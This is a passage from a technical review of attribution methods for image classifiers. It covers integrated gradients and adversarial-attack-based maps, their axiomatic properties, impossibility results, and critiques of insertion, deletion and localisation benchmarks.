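The line-integral identity gives completeness on any path where the slopes exist, and a program that takes finite steps approximates it. The identity doesn't apply to a path that runs along a kink, because the slopes don't exist there. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that this makes IG undefined for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. IG has this problem only when the straight line between its endpoints happens to run along a kink, but following the model's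 gradients can lead a path onto a kink, as it did for IG² in the earlier example.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that completeness guarantees sensitivity, because if only one feature differs from the baseline, it must account for the whole change in score. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* restricts the argument to monotone paths, on which each feature moves in only one direction. On other paths the argument can fail. For example, a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ might go through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The score $x_1(1 - x_2)$ then stays at 0 until the last stretch, where $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0 and the score rises to 1. The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, but $x_2$ gets all the credit even though only $x_1$ differs between the endpoints.

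An attack that descends the explained score satisfies sensitivity for another reason. Each movement of a feature adds to its total, as shown earlier, so any feature whose final value differs from its original has a positive attribution.

IG does not guarantee this. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, where IG attributes the whole change to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$. The guarantee depends on the explained score driving the attack. In AGI and IG², a different quantity moves the input, so a feature's positive and negative terms can cancel.

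### Unused features, implementation and symmetry

If the explained score does not depend on a feature, its gradient with respect to that feature is zero everywhere, so the feature's attribution is zero on any path and with any step size. This holds only for the quantity whose gradient the method sums. MFABA sums the gradient of the loss, which depends on every class's logit, so a feature that affects only a wrong class's logit can still have a nonzero attribution.

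An attribution method can satisfy completeness and still give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), by Myana and colleagues, divides each change in score among the features with weights proportional to $e^{g_i^2/\tau}$, where $g_i$ is the slope for feature $i$ and $\tau$ is a setting for which they found that 3 worked well. The weights sum to one, so the attributions sum to the right total, but a feature with a slope of zero still gets a positive weight. For a model with two features whose score is $x_1$, the slopes are 1 and 0, and ERIG with $\tau = 3$ gives the unused feature about 42% of the total.

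Implementation invariance carries over to attacks because both the attack's steps and the credit assigned to each feature depend only on the model's outputs and their gradients. If the attack makes random choices, it must use the same random numbers on both networks being compared. For a method such as AGI, the two networks must also give the same scores for all classes, because other classes determine the path.

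Kinks are an exception in practice. The functions $x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ are identical, but common software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so at $x = 0$ it computes a slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second. An attack that starts there moves with the first version but stalls with the second. IG's path doesn't depend on the slopes, so the wrong slope would affect at most one of its sample points.

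Under the symmetry axiom, two features that play interchangeable roles in the model must receive equal attributions if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A signed or steepest-descent attack satisfies this axiom because the two features start with equal values and equal gradients, so each step changes both by the same amount and they stay equal to the end.

The axiom may not apply when another class determines the direction of the attack. In the earlier three-class model, the logit of A was $x_1 + x_2$, which gives the features equal weight, and the input was $(1,1)$. The attack towards C ended at $(2,0)$ and gave attributions of −1 and 1. This does not violate the axiom, because the features have different values at the endpoint, but a user who expected equal attributions would not get them.

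### Linearity

One feature is enough to show that attack paths break linearity, which requires attributions to add up when models are added. Let a signed attack of length 1 move the feature by 1 in whichever direction lowers the score, and compare it with IG from a baseline that is 1 below the input:

| Score | Slope | Movement in the attack | Attack attribution | IG attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
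| $2x$ | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| $-x$ | −1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| Their sum, $x$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The attack attributions of the two scores add up to 3, but their sum receives 1. IG passes, since $2 - 1 = 1$.

IG satisfies linearity because it uses the same path for all three scores. On any fixed path $\gamma$, the gradient of $aF + bG$ is $a$ times the gradient of $F$ plus $b$ times the gradient of $G$, and integration preserves the sum. The attack takes one path for $2x$ and the opposite path for $-x$. If we used the path it found for the sum for all three scores, the attributions would be 2, −1 and 1, and linearity would hold.

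It also holds for signed attacks of equal length when the two models' slopes have the same signs all along the path, because the attack then moves the input in the same way for both models and for their sum. It can fail for steepest descent, which over one unit of time gives $x$ an attribution of 1 and $2x$ an attribution of 4, so doubling the score quadruples its attribution.

The attack maps of two models are not guaranteed to add up to the attack map of their sum, even if this does not formally violate the linearity axiom. One could argue that the axiom does not apply, because it compares attributions with the same baseline and the attacks on $2x$ and $-x$ end at different points. But someone who averages the scores of two models to make a better one can explain the result by averaging their IG maps, while with attack maps they have to run a new attack on the combined model.

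The failure also lets one feature's slope affect another feature's credit. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* proves that if a method satisfies linearity and gives zero to unused features, a feature's attribution depends only on the input, the baseline and that feature's own slope. Consider two models with scores $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 x_2 - 3x_2$ at the input $(2,1)$. The slope for $x_1$ is $x_2$ in both. A signed attack of length 0.5 lowers $x_2$ in the first model and gives $x_1$ a credit of 0.375. In the second model it raises $x_2$, and $x_1$ receives 0.625. The term $-3x_2$ doesn't involve $x_1$, but it changes the path along which the program measures the slope of $x_1$.

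Linearity can still fail when the endpoints are fixed. In the earlier simplified version of Guided IG, the path from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(2, 1)$ moved $x_1$ first for the score $x_1 x_2$, and $x_2$ received an attribution of 1. Adding $3x_1$ to the score makes the slope for $x_1$ larger than the slope for $x_2$, so $x_2$ moves first and receives only 0.5.

### The ABE framework

The most general claim that attack paths satisfy the axioms comes from ABE (Attribution-Based Explainability), a software framework in which Zhu and colleagues implemented 17 attribution methods. Zhu and colleagues say that whatever rule moves the input in the accumulation loop, the result satisfies sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness. They argue for sensitivity and completeness as follows:

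1. Divide the path from the baseline $x^0$ to the input $x^T$ into $T$ steps.
2. For each step, write $f(x^t) = f(x^{t-1}) + \nabla f(x^{t-1}) \cdot (x^t - x^{t-1})$.
3. Add up the $T$ equations. The intermediate scores cancel, which leaves $f(x^T) - f(x^0)$ on one side and the sum of the products on the other.
4. Split each product into one term per feature. The attributions therefore sum to the difference in score.
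5. If the two scores differ, at least one attribution must be non-zero, so the method satisfies sensitivity.

Step 2 treats a first-order approximation as an equality, which can violate sensitivity as well as completeness. If the score is $x^2$ and the loop takes a single step from 0 to 1, the slope at the start is 0, so the loop attributes nothing to the model's only feature. With $T$ equal steps, it attributes $1 - 1/T$, which approaches the correct value of 1 as $T$ grows.

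Zhu and colleagues require each update to stay close to the current point, and they write the same expansion with an approximation sign when they justify signed steps. The argument for completeness is therefore easy to repair by stating it for a smooth score in the limit of small steps.

Step 5 has a separate problem that smaller steps cannot fix. Showing that some feature has a non-zero attribution does not show that the right one does. In the example of $x_1(1 - x_2)$, the non-zero attribution went to $x_2$, while sensitivity required one for $x_1$. ABE's formula for sensitivity is even stricter, since it requires a non-zero attribution for every feature that differs from the baseline whenever the scores differ. This contradicts the axiom about unused features. If the score is $x_1$ and both features change from 0 to 1, the formula requires a non-zero attribution for $x_2$, which does not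 affect the score. IG would fail this version of sensitivity, although ABE's table of methods lists IG as satisfying it.

The argument and the published algorithm also use different sums. The argument uses the sum of the gradient of the score $f$ from the baseline to the input, whereas the algorithm starts at the input and sums the gradient of a loss. If an attack lowers the correct class's probability from 0.88 to 0.5, the exact attributions of the cross-entropy loss sum to about 0.57, while the probability has fallen by 0.38. The algorithm satisfies completeness for the loss, up to numerical error, but a user who expects the attributions to sum to the change in probability will get the wrong total.

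ABE's table credits AGI with sensitivity and implementation invariance but not completeness, and Zhu and colleagues write that AGI satisfies completeness only "locally". Pan and colleagues claim all three properties for AGI "due to the nature of path integration". Both descriptions make sense if we separate one false class from the sum over many. The exact integral for a single false class sums to the drop in the true class's score between the input and that attack's endpoint. Adding up $k$ attacks gives

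$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( f_t(x) - f_t(x^{(i)}) \right) = k f_t(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_t(x^{(i)})$$

where $f_t$ is the true class's score and $x^{(i)}$ is the endpoint of attack $i$. This total does not compare the input with any single baseline.

Dividing the total by $k$ would give the score at the input minus the average score at the endpoints. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* uses this form of completeness for methods that average over several baselines. In the three-class model, the total would fall from 0.69 to about 0.35. Dividing by $k$ doesn't change the ranking of the features, so AGI's maps would look the same.

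### Uniqueness results for path methods

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that IG satisfies the axioms and, more strongly, that path methods are the only methods that always satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and zero attribution for unused features. If this were true, anyone who accepted these four axioms would have to use a path method.

The result comes from a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 about sharing the cost of a project. In his theorem, each $x_i$ is one participant's demand, and $F$ is the cost of meeting all the demands. Friedman assumed that zero demand costs nothing, that extra demand never lowers the cost, and that nobody's share is negative. Under these conditions, the methods that satisfy completeness and linearity and assign zero to unused features are exactly the monotone path methods and their averages.

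Friedman's conditions don't hold for classifiers, because a classifier's score can fall when a feature rises, and attributions can be negative. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that the uniqueness claim fails without these conditions. Its counterexample is the score $x_1 x_2$ on the path used above, from $(0,0)$ through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to $(1,0)$, which gives attributions of 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. The method satisfies all four axioms because the path is fixed. But raising either feature never lowers this score, so no monotone path or average of monotone paths could give a negative attribution.

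Adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, solves this problem. It requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy all the axioms are then again averages of monotone path methods, at least for smooth scores. For networks with kinks, the result also requires that almost all the paths spend no time on the kinks. It is still an open question whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of path methods of some kind.

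Further axioms are needed to single out IG. The Shapley value, which underlies SHAP, also averages over monotone paths. There is one path for each order in which the features can be switched, one at a time, from baseline to input. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, the Shapley value gives each feature one half, whereas IG gave $x_1$ everything. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

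They argued that IG is at least the only single-path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas found counterexamples in 2021, according to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who restore the result by adding affine scale invariance, which means that changing units doesn't change the attributions. IG is the only monotone path method with both properties.

Signed attacks fail affine scale invariance because their shares depend on the units. For example, if we record $x_2$ in units a tenth of the size in the score $3x_1 - x_2$, its slope changes from −1 to −0.1 and the first feature's share rises from 75% to about 97%.

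Attack paths need not be monotone. A signed attack on $x_1 x_2$ from $(1, 0.5)$ first lowers both features. At a distance of 0.5, $x_2$ passes zero, which reverses the slope for $x_1$, so the attack starts raising $x_1$ again. At a distance of 1, the attack reaches $(1, -0.5)$, with $x_1$ back at its starting value. The exact attributions for the drop in output are 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.75 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients between the same two points would attribute the whole drop of 1 to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs.

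The credit for $x_1$ describes how the attack lowered the score along its path, but it is hard to interpret as a difference between the input and the endpoint. Doubling back isn't always a defect. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* notes that when IG moves the input in a straight line, the values inside a network's hidden layers can rise and fall, so attributing the score to those values can mean following a non-monotone path.

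An attack that descends the explained score never produces a negative attribution, so it trivially satisfies non-decreasing positivity. But it violates linearity, so the uniqueness theorems don't apply to it and can't be used to argue that an attack path is the right one.

### The impossibility theorem

An attribution that satisfies more axioms is not necessarily more useful. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can learn from an attribution about how the model behaves near the input. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and wants to know whether raising a loan applicant's credit score would raise or lower the model's output. They need a rule that answers correctly for every model they might face.

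The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Here, a method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference in score between the input and whatever baseline the user names. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature receives what it would receive if its own $f_j$ were the whole model. IG and SHAP satisfy both conditions.

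Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all the models with rising scores, that the user's rule answers "rising", and let sensitivity be the lowest probability of answering "falling" over the models with falling scores. (This sensitivity is unrelated to the axiom.) Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin achieves one half for each, and by the theorem, no rule based on the attribution can improve on this kind of trade-off.

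The proof relies on the fact that a model can behave in any way between the baseline and the input. For example, suppose two models each use a single feature, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2. One model's score is $x/2$. The other's rises from 0 to 3 at $x = 1$ and then falls with a slope of −2. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, although one score is rising at the input and the other is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any local behaviour can be combined with any attribution in this way. They assume that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about and that the models can be piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are.

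The theorem limits what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, in the worst case and without further knowledge of the model. It does not say that the two axioms conflict, since IG satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, which suggests a broader result.

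Problems also arise outside the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues considered models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution did not match the direction of the score at $x = 1$ for between a quarter and a half of the models.

Attack paths fall outside the theorem because they always lack completeness for a baseline of the user's choosing, since the attack determines the endpoint. Zhu and colleagues give a different reason: they claim that attacks are inherently not linear, and that this demonstrates that the resulting attributions perform better than random selection. But attacks are usually linear in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense. A signed attack of fixed length is, even though it fails the linearity axiom of IG. When a score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature moves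 according to its own slope alone. For $3x_1 - x_2$ and a length of 1, the attributions are 3 and 1, the same as for $3x_1$ and $-x_2$ separately. Linearity in this sense can fail if the attack stops at the boundary, because the other features then affect how long it runs.

Whichever condition fails, the conclusion about performance doesn't follow. The theorem limits how well a method can perform if it meets the conditions. Breaking them removes that limit but doesn't guarantee any minimum performance. For example, a program that returns random numbers is neither complete nor linear, and it performs exactly as well as random guessing.

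The attack attribution provides a more relevant counterexample. A signed attack of length 1 gives the scores $x$ and $-x$ the same attribution, 1. A rule based only on the attribution therefore can't distinguish the two models, and can only guess whether the score rises or falls as $x$ increases. The attack moves the feature in opposite directions for the two models, but the attribution discards that information. Recording each feature's movement next to its credit would preserve it.

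Attack paths are better suited to showing whether the model responds to a feature at all. If the attack stays inside the neighbourhood of interest, the model's behaviour near a distant baseline cannot affect the result. A feature with no local effect receives zero attribution, and a feature with a non-zero slope at the input receives a positive one. The plain gradient has the same advantage, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, it always correctly shows whether the model responds to a feature.

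Their experiments show that the advantage can be of little use in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to judge the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing. The gradient and two other local methods, which the theorem does not cover, could do better on simple tabular data but were no better than random guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what question the user needs answered, then evaluating the model many times to answer it.

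Other impossibility results don't depend on linearity. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated. Its core theorem relies only on the Rashomon property, which roughly means that equally good models can rank the same features differently. Changing the integration path does not remove the disagreement between models.

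## Testing whether the maps find what the model uses

Researchers test whether a map picks out the pixels a model relies on by altering pixels in the order the map ranks them, comparing the map with a person's outline of the object, or scrambling the model's weights. These tests often disagree, and a map can score well for reasons other than being a good explanation.

### Insertion and deletion

The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores pixels in order of attribution, highest first, while recording the probability of the predicted class. The deletion test starts from the original image and blanks pixels in the same order. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, define the two scores as averages over a set $Q$ of fractions:

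$$\text{Ins} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} P\left(x^{\text{low}}_q\right), \qquad \text{Del} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} P\left(x^{\text{top}}_q\right)$$

Here $x^{\text{low}}_q$ is the image with its lowest-ranked fraction $q$ of pixels blanked, and $x^{\text{top}}_q$ is the image with its highest-ranked fraction $q$ blanked. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

The insertion and deletion tests detect different mistakes. Suppose an invented model takes three pixels, all equal to 1, and its score doesn't depend on $x_3$. The correct order is $x_1, x_2, x_3$, and a faulty order is $x_1, x_3, x_2$. If the score is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough for a score of 1. Both orders then have an insertion score of 0.75, but the fault raises the deletion score from 0.5 to 0.75. If the score is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a score of 1 requires both pixels. Both orders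 then have a deletion score of 0.25, but the fault lowers the insertion score from 0.5 to 0.25.

Both tests use only the order of the attributions, not their sizes. In a linear model, signed steps and steepest descent would therefore get identical scores, although they divide the drop among the features differently.

A random map has the same expected score on insertion and deletion if both tests use the same blank, because in both the model receives random subsets of pixels of every size. The difference between the two scores is therefore zero on average for a random map, which makes this difference easier to interpret than either score alone.

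### AGI against a single gradient

Pan and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. They compared AGI, which adds up the results of attacks towards several false classes, with IG starting from a black image and with a saliency map, which needs only one gradient.

| Map | InceptionV3 insertion | InceptionV3 deletion | ResNet152 insertion | ResNet152 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
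| Saliency map | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 1 class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 5 classes | 0.503 | 0.043 | 0.475 | 0.052 |
| AGI, 10 classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
| AGI, 20 classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

AGI with 20 classes had the best insertion score on both networks, but on InceptionV3 it beat the saliency map by only 0.024. Subtracting the deletion scores from the insertion scores reduces that lead to 0.012. AGI with ten classes or fewer did worse than the saliency map there. On ResNet152, AGI with 20 classes beat the saliency map by 0.096, but AGI with one class only matched it.

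A single attack path did no better than the gradient at its starting point, so AGI's lead over the saliency map depended on adding up results across classes. This raised the insertion score by 0.153 on InceptionV3 and 0.098 on ResNet152. It brings in more comparisons, as Pan and colleagues intended, but it also combines up to 400 gradients of the true class's score, which should cancel some of their noise. Separating these effects would have required a control that averages as many gradients without attacking anything.

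IG had the lowest deletion score on both networks, and AGI's deletion score rose as it used more classes. Pan and colleagues conclude that AGI is the better method, but this depends on giving more weight to insertion than to deletion, as they do.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues also used 1,000 ImageNet images and an Inception-v3 network to test AttEXplore+, the framework that accepts different attacks. They reported an insertion score of 0.198 for a saliency map, which uses one gradient, while Pan and colleagues reported 0.537. AGI scored 0.423 in Zhu and colleagues' test, a large lead over the saliency map, but its lead in Pan and colleagues' test was small. The papers may have combined colour channels, treated negative values or blanked pixels differently, and each of these choices can change the result.

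The same comparison shows why a random map is a useful control. It includes Expected Gradients (which Zhuo and Ge call Expected IG), a method that averages IG over baselines drawn from real images. On Inception-v3, it scored 0.304 on insertion and 0.301 on deletion, about what we would expect if it ranked pixels almost at random. If so, a random order would score near 0.3 on insertion, higher than IG's 0.227. Several established methods might therefore score worse than a random map on this test, but we can't confirm this without scoring random maps in the same program.

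### Does the attack itself matter?

AttEXplore follows the loss gradient, averaged over copies of the image with altered frequencies. Its developers also tested a version labelled "NoAttack", one with plain PGD, and others with fewer steps or copies. The table gives the insertion scores on three networks.

| Version | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "NoAttack" | 0.396 | 0.258 | 0.212 |
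| PGD | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.226 |
| Altered copies, one step | 0.424 | 0.347 | 0.265 |
| Altered copies, ten steps, one copy per step | 0.454 | 0.384 | 0.292 |
| Full method (ten steps, 20 copies per step) | 0.464 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

PGD improved on "NoAttack" by only 0.006 on Inception-v3, 0.032 on ResNet-50 and 0.014 on VGG-16. The full method improved on "NoAttack" by 0.069, 0.144 and 0.098 respectively. PGD helped more with deletion. It lowered the score on ResNet-50 from 0.046 to 0.029, slightly better than the full method's 0.031.

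The "NoAttack" label may be misleading. The scores in that row are almost the same as those Zhu and colleagues later reported for MFABA (0.396, 0.258 and 0.215), which follows an ordinary attack path. This version may therefore have dropped only the altered copies and still moved the image along the loss gradient. In that case, the comparison measures the benefit of the alterations, not of attacking.

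The one-step version is more informative because it involves no path. All its gradients come from copies of the original image, and every pixel moves by the same amount, so the map is just the absolute value of an average gradient. It still reached between 85% and 91% of the full method's insertion score and beat PGD on all three networks.

Moving the image seems to help. Assuming the other settings were the defaults, ten steps with one copy each used half as many gradients as one step with 20 copies, yet scored about 0.03 to 0.04 higher. None of these versions tests whether the image has to move towards a wrong answer. Taking gradients after random steps of the same size might work equally well.

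Zhu and colleagues then compared nine attacks on five networks, including two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They conclude that attacks that transfer better between models produce better maps. The results for the strongest attacks support this. MIG had the highest insertion score on Inception-v3 (0.534, against 0.407 for PGD), VGG16 and ViT-B/16, and GRA had the highest on ResNet-50 and MaxViT-T.

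The other transferable attacks fit this conclusion less well. On MaxViT-T, PGD scored 0.540, and six of the seven attacks designed to transfer did worse, including MIG at 0.525.

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over copies of the image with random noise, is a useful comparison because it smooths the gradient without attacking the model. On MaxViT-T it had the best insertion score of any map tested, 0.643, ahead of 0.637 for the optimised AttEXplore++ and 0.608 for AGI. On ViT-B/16 it narrowly beat AGI but trailed AttEXplore++. It had the lowest deletion score on both transformers. The attack-based maps did clearly better on the three convolutional networks, where SmoothGrad scored 0.293, 0.233 and 0.141 on insertion, and AGI scored 0.423, 0.379 and 0.273.

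### Comparing maps with human annotations

Localisation tests measure whether the attributions fall on the object that a person has marked. Wang and colleagues, who proposed boundary attributions, chose this kind of test because they wanted to know whether a network associates the right features with a label. Their comparison on 1,500 ImageNet images used four measures:

- Overlap compares the area of positive attributions with the object's bounding box.
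- Energy is the share of the map's attribution that lies inside the box.
- Positive share is the proportion of attributions inside the box that are positive.
- Concentration is higher when large attributions inside the box lie close to the map's centre of mass.

The table gives the averages for a ResNet50 with standard training.

| Map | Overlap | Energy | Positive share | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
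| BIG (IG from the boundary) | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 4.35 |
| BSM (gradient at the boundary) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3.88 |
| AGI | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 4.01 |
| IG from black | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 3.97 |
| Saliency map | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 4.06 |

BIG's largest advantage is in positive share, but some of that advantage follows from how the method is built. Its attributions are mostly positive because an attack tends to move each pixel against its slope, whether or not the pixel belongs to the object. In a linear model, BIG would have no negative attributions and would have a positive share of 1 for any box. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of baseline may explain BIG's and AGI's results on positive share and concentration.

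Overlap may have the same problem. If it is the shared area divided by the combined area, and the box covers half the image, a map with random signs would score about 0.33 and a map that is positive everywhere would score 0.5. Energy doesn't have this problem, and on that measure SmoothGrad did as well as BIG.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether IG localises better on images where it resembles BIG. The correlation between IG's similarity to BIG and its localisation score was 0.35 for overlap and 0.30 for energy. This supports the idea that information about the boundary is useful, although similarity to BIG accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores between images.

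Zhuo and Ge compared IG² with six other methods on ImageNet, using outlines of the object instead of boxes. In the table, outline AUC is the probability that a random pixel on the object ranks above a random pixel off it, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. "Adding" and "deleting" are versions of insertion and deletion. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by switching groups of pixels on and off.

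| Map | Outline AUC | Adding | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.482 | 0.467 | 0.209 |
| IG from black | 0.536 | 0.476 | 0.205 |
| Guided IG | 0.599 | 0.545 | 0.212 |
| Expected IG | 0.666 | 0.557 | 0.116 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.694 | 0.543 | 0.206 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.747 | 0.561 | 0.274 |
| IG² | 0.805 | 0.656 | 0.115 |

Expected IG is the fairest comparison, because it uses references drawn from the same images as IG² but follows a straight line to each of them. IG² was clearly better than Expected IG on outline AUC and adding, and practically equal on deleting. Its lead was smaller on the TREC questions, where it scored 0.942 for adding against 0.940 for Expected IG. On the wafer maps, DeepSHAP had a better outline AUC (0.863 against 0.849) and a better deletion score than IG², but IG² scored 0.008 better on adding.

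Zhuo and Ge didn't include AGI or boundary attributions, so these results support IG² over IG and Shapley-based methods but don't show how it compares with other attack-based maps. The choice of references also affected the scores. In ImageNet photographs with distracting objects, references from classes similar to the predicted one raised outline AUC from 0.864 to 0.905, but in photographs with plain backgrounds they lowered it from 0.781 to 0.755.

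A separate test on synthetic data, where researchers can compute each feature's true effect, did include random attributions. Faithfulness, the correlation between attributions and estimated effects, clearly separated the random map, which scored −0.033, from IG², which scored 0.610. Monotonicity, which checks whether more highly ranked features have larger effects, barely separated random from useful maps. The random map scored 0.458, better than IG at 0.440 and close to IG² at 0.486.

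Human annotations have a more basic limit, because they mark the object rather than the evidence the model uses. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and therefore score badly against the annotations. Wang and colleagues also found annotation boxes that missed relevant objects or were too large.

### Randomising the model

In a model-randomisation test, researchers replace the trained weights with random ones and recompute the map. If the map hardly changes, it may show the edges in the photograph instead of anything the model has learned. A related test changes the label and checks whether the map changes too.

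Pan and colleagues report that AGI passed both tests, while Guided Backpropagation, which sends only positive gradients back through the network, failed the label test. Their published evidence comes from a single photograph. Even a poor map can pass, because the tests show only whether a map depends on the model and the label.

Attack-based maps can change between runs even when the weights stay the same, because the attack may use a random starting point or a new sample of false classes. A change in the map after the weights are randomised is therefore meaningful only if it is larger than the change between two runs on the trained network.

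### How a map can score well for the wrong reasons

The insertion and deletion tests use images with large blank areas, which the model rarely or never saw in training. The probability may therefore fall because of the blanking rather than the loss of evidence. According to Zhang and McMillan, Nieradzik and colleagues found that such artefacts can distort the ranking of methods, and proposed adversarial changes that stay close to realistic images. Such changes could make the tests fairer in general, but they might favour attack-based maps, since the attack that produces the map and the one that tests it may target the same sensitive pixels.

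Another way to avoid unfamiliar images is to retrain the model after removing features. Zhuo and Ge did this on their synthetic data, where IG² scored 0.377, IG 0.356 and random attributions 0.332. However, a retrained model may use different features from the original, so this test is a better measure of which features carry information about the label than of which ones the original model used.

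Deletion can also work like an attack, because blanking a few scattered pixels may change the model's answer while the object remains plainly visible. For this reason, Pan and colleagues caution that very low deletion scores are less informative about a map's quality. All their deletion scores were at or below 0.06, so IG's lead over AGI on this test may reflect how well blanking its scattered pixels fools the network.

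Insertion may have the opposite bias, towards smooth maps, because restoring a connected patch produces a more natural picture than restoring scattered dots. The results of Zhang and McMillan fit this explanation. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps highlight broad regions, had an insertion score of 0.563, compared with 0.395 for SmoothGrad, 0.257 for a saliency map and 0.154 for IG. The finer maps did better on deletion, where lower is better: IG scored 0.065 and Grad-CAM 0.139. AGI may also score better on insertion when adding up classes makes its map smoother. Blurring the saliency map before scoring it would be a simple way to test the effect of smoothness.

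Zhang and McMillan also showed that a map can score well while the network reaches its answer through different internal computations. They wrote a program, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), that uses gradients to choose the pixels that raise the insertion score most. On 3,000 ImageNet images, its maps scored 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50, while the best existing scores were 0.487 and 0.566.

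They then tested whether the high scores depended on the features behind the original prediction:

1. For the unaltered image, find the internal channel whose removal lowers the predicted class's probability most, and set it to zero.
2. Repeat with the remaining channels until the probability has fallen by half.
3. Run the insertion test again with all of these channels switched off.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the old one.

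With EQO, 79% of the score remained on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, compared with between 36% and 46% for the existing methods in the main comparison. Switching off the same number of random channels barely lowered the score for any method, so damage to the network does not by itself explain the drop. EQO could also make the networks predict a requested class from an all-black image, in about 95% of cases on VGG16 and 97% on ResNet50.

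EQO resembles an attack on the insertion test. AGI and the other attack-based maps don't optimise the insertion score, but Zhang and McMillan didn't test them, so we don't know how well their scores would hold up. The channel test also has limits, because setting channels to zero can put the network in an unnatural state. On the transformer DeiT-Small, a version of the test that masks image patches gave 0.453 for EQO and 0.467 for an existing method, so it didn't separate the two.

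### Who ran the tests

Most of the evidence for attack-based maps comes from the people who developed them. The closest to independent checks are tests of AGI by rival teams, each of which was promoting its own method. Zhu and colleagues found that AGI had a higher insertion score than IG on all five of their networks, so the evidence for that advantage doesn't come only from Pan and colleagues' program. But AGI scored slightly lower than IG on overlap and energy in Wang and colleagues' test, and Akhtar and Jalwana found that IG starting from an image of average colour did better than AGI.

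Recent comparisons of ordinary gradient methods suggest which controls to use. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), IG performed about as well as a single gradient, and SmoothGrad beat both on all six measures reported for the three methods. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) includes random attributions, but none of its five standard methods (a plain gradient, IG, SmoothGrad and two versions of Grad-CAM) uses an attack. Both papers also propose their own methods.

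### Judging a new attack-based map

Since the gains may come from smoothing, positive signs or the endpoint, a test of a new method has to vary these separately:

1. Use the same images, explained class, blank and post-processing for every map. Report how many attacks failed.
2. Score a random order, a plain gradient and a blurred gradient. Add SmoothGrad with as many gradient evaluations as the new method uses.
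3. Keep the attack's endpoint but replace its path with a straight line, to isolate the effect of the route.
4. Replace the attack with random steps of the same size. Zhu and colleagues allow any rule for moving the input in their ABE framework, so a random path is a legitimate control. If the attack adds up absolute slopes, the control should too. Otherwise it may lose merely because its attributions have random signs.
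5. Report insertion, deletion and the difference between them for at least two kinds of blank, with confidence intervals for the differences between methods on the same images.
6. Randomise the weights, and compare the change in the map with the change between repeated runs on the trained model.
7. Repeat the insertion test with the channels behind the original prediction switched off, and include a synthetic task in which the important features are known.

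If the random steps in the fourth test score as well as the attack, the map may still be useful, but not because of the attack.

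## How adversarial training changes the relationship

Adversarial training is meant to make a classifier harder to fool by training it on the inputs that an attack finds. It also changes the classifier's attributions, and can bring attack-based and ordinary attribution maps closer together.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attack has raised it as far as the distance limit allows:

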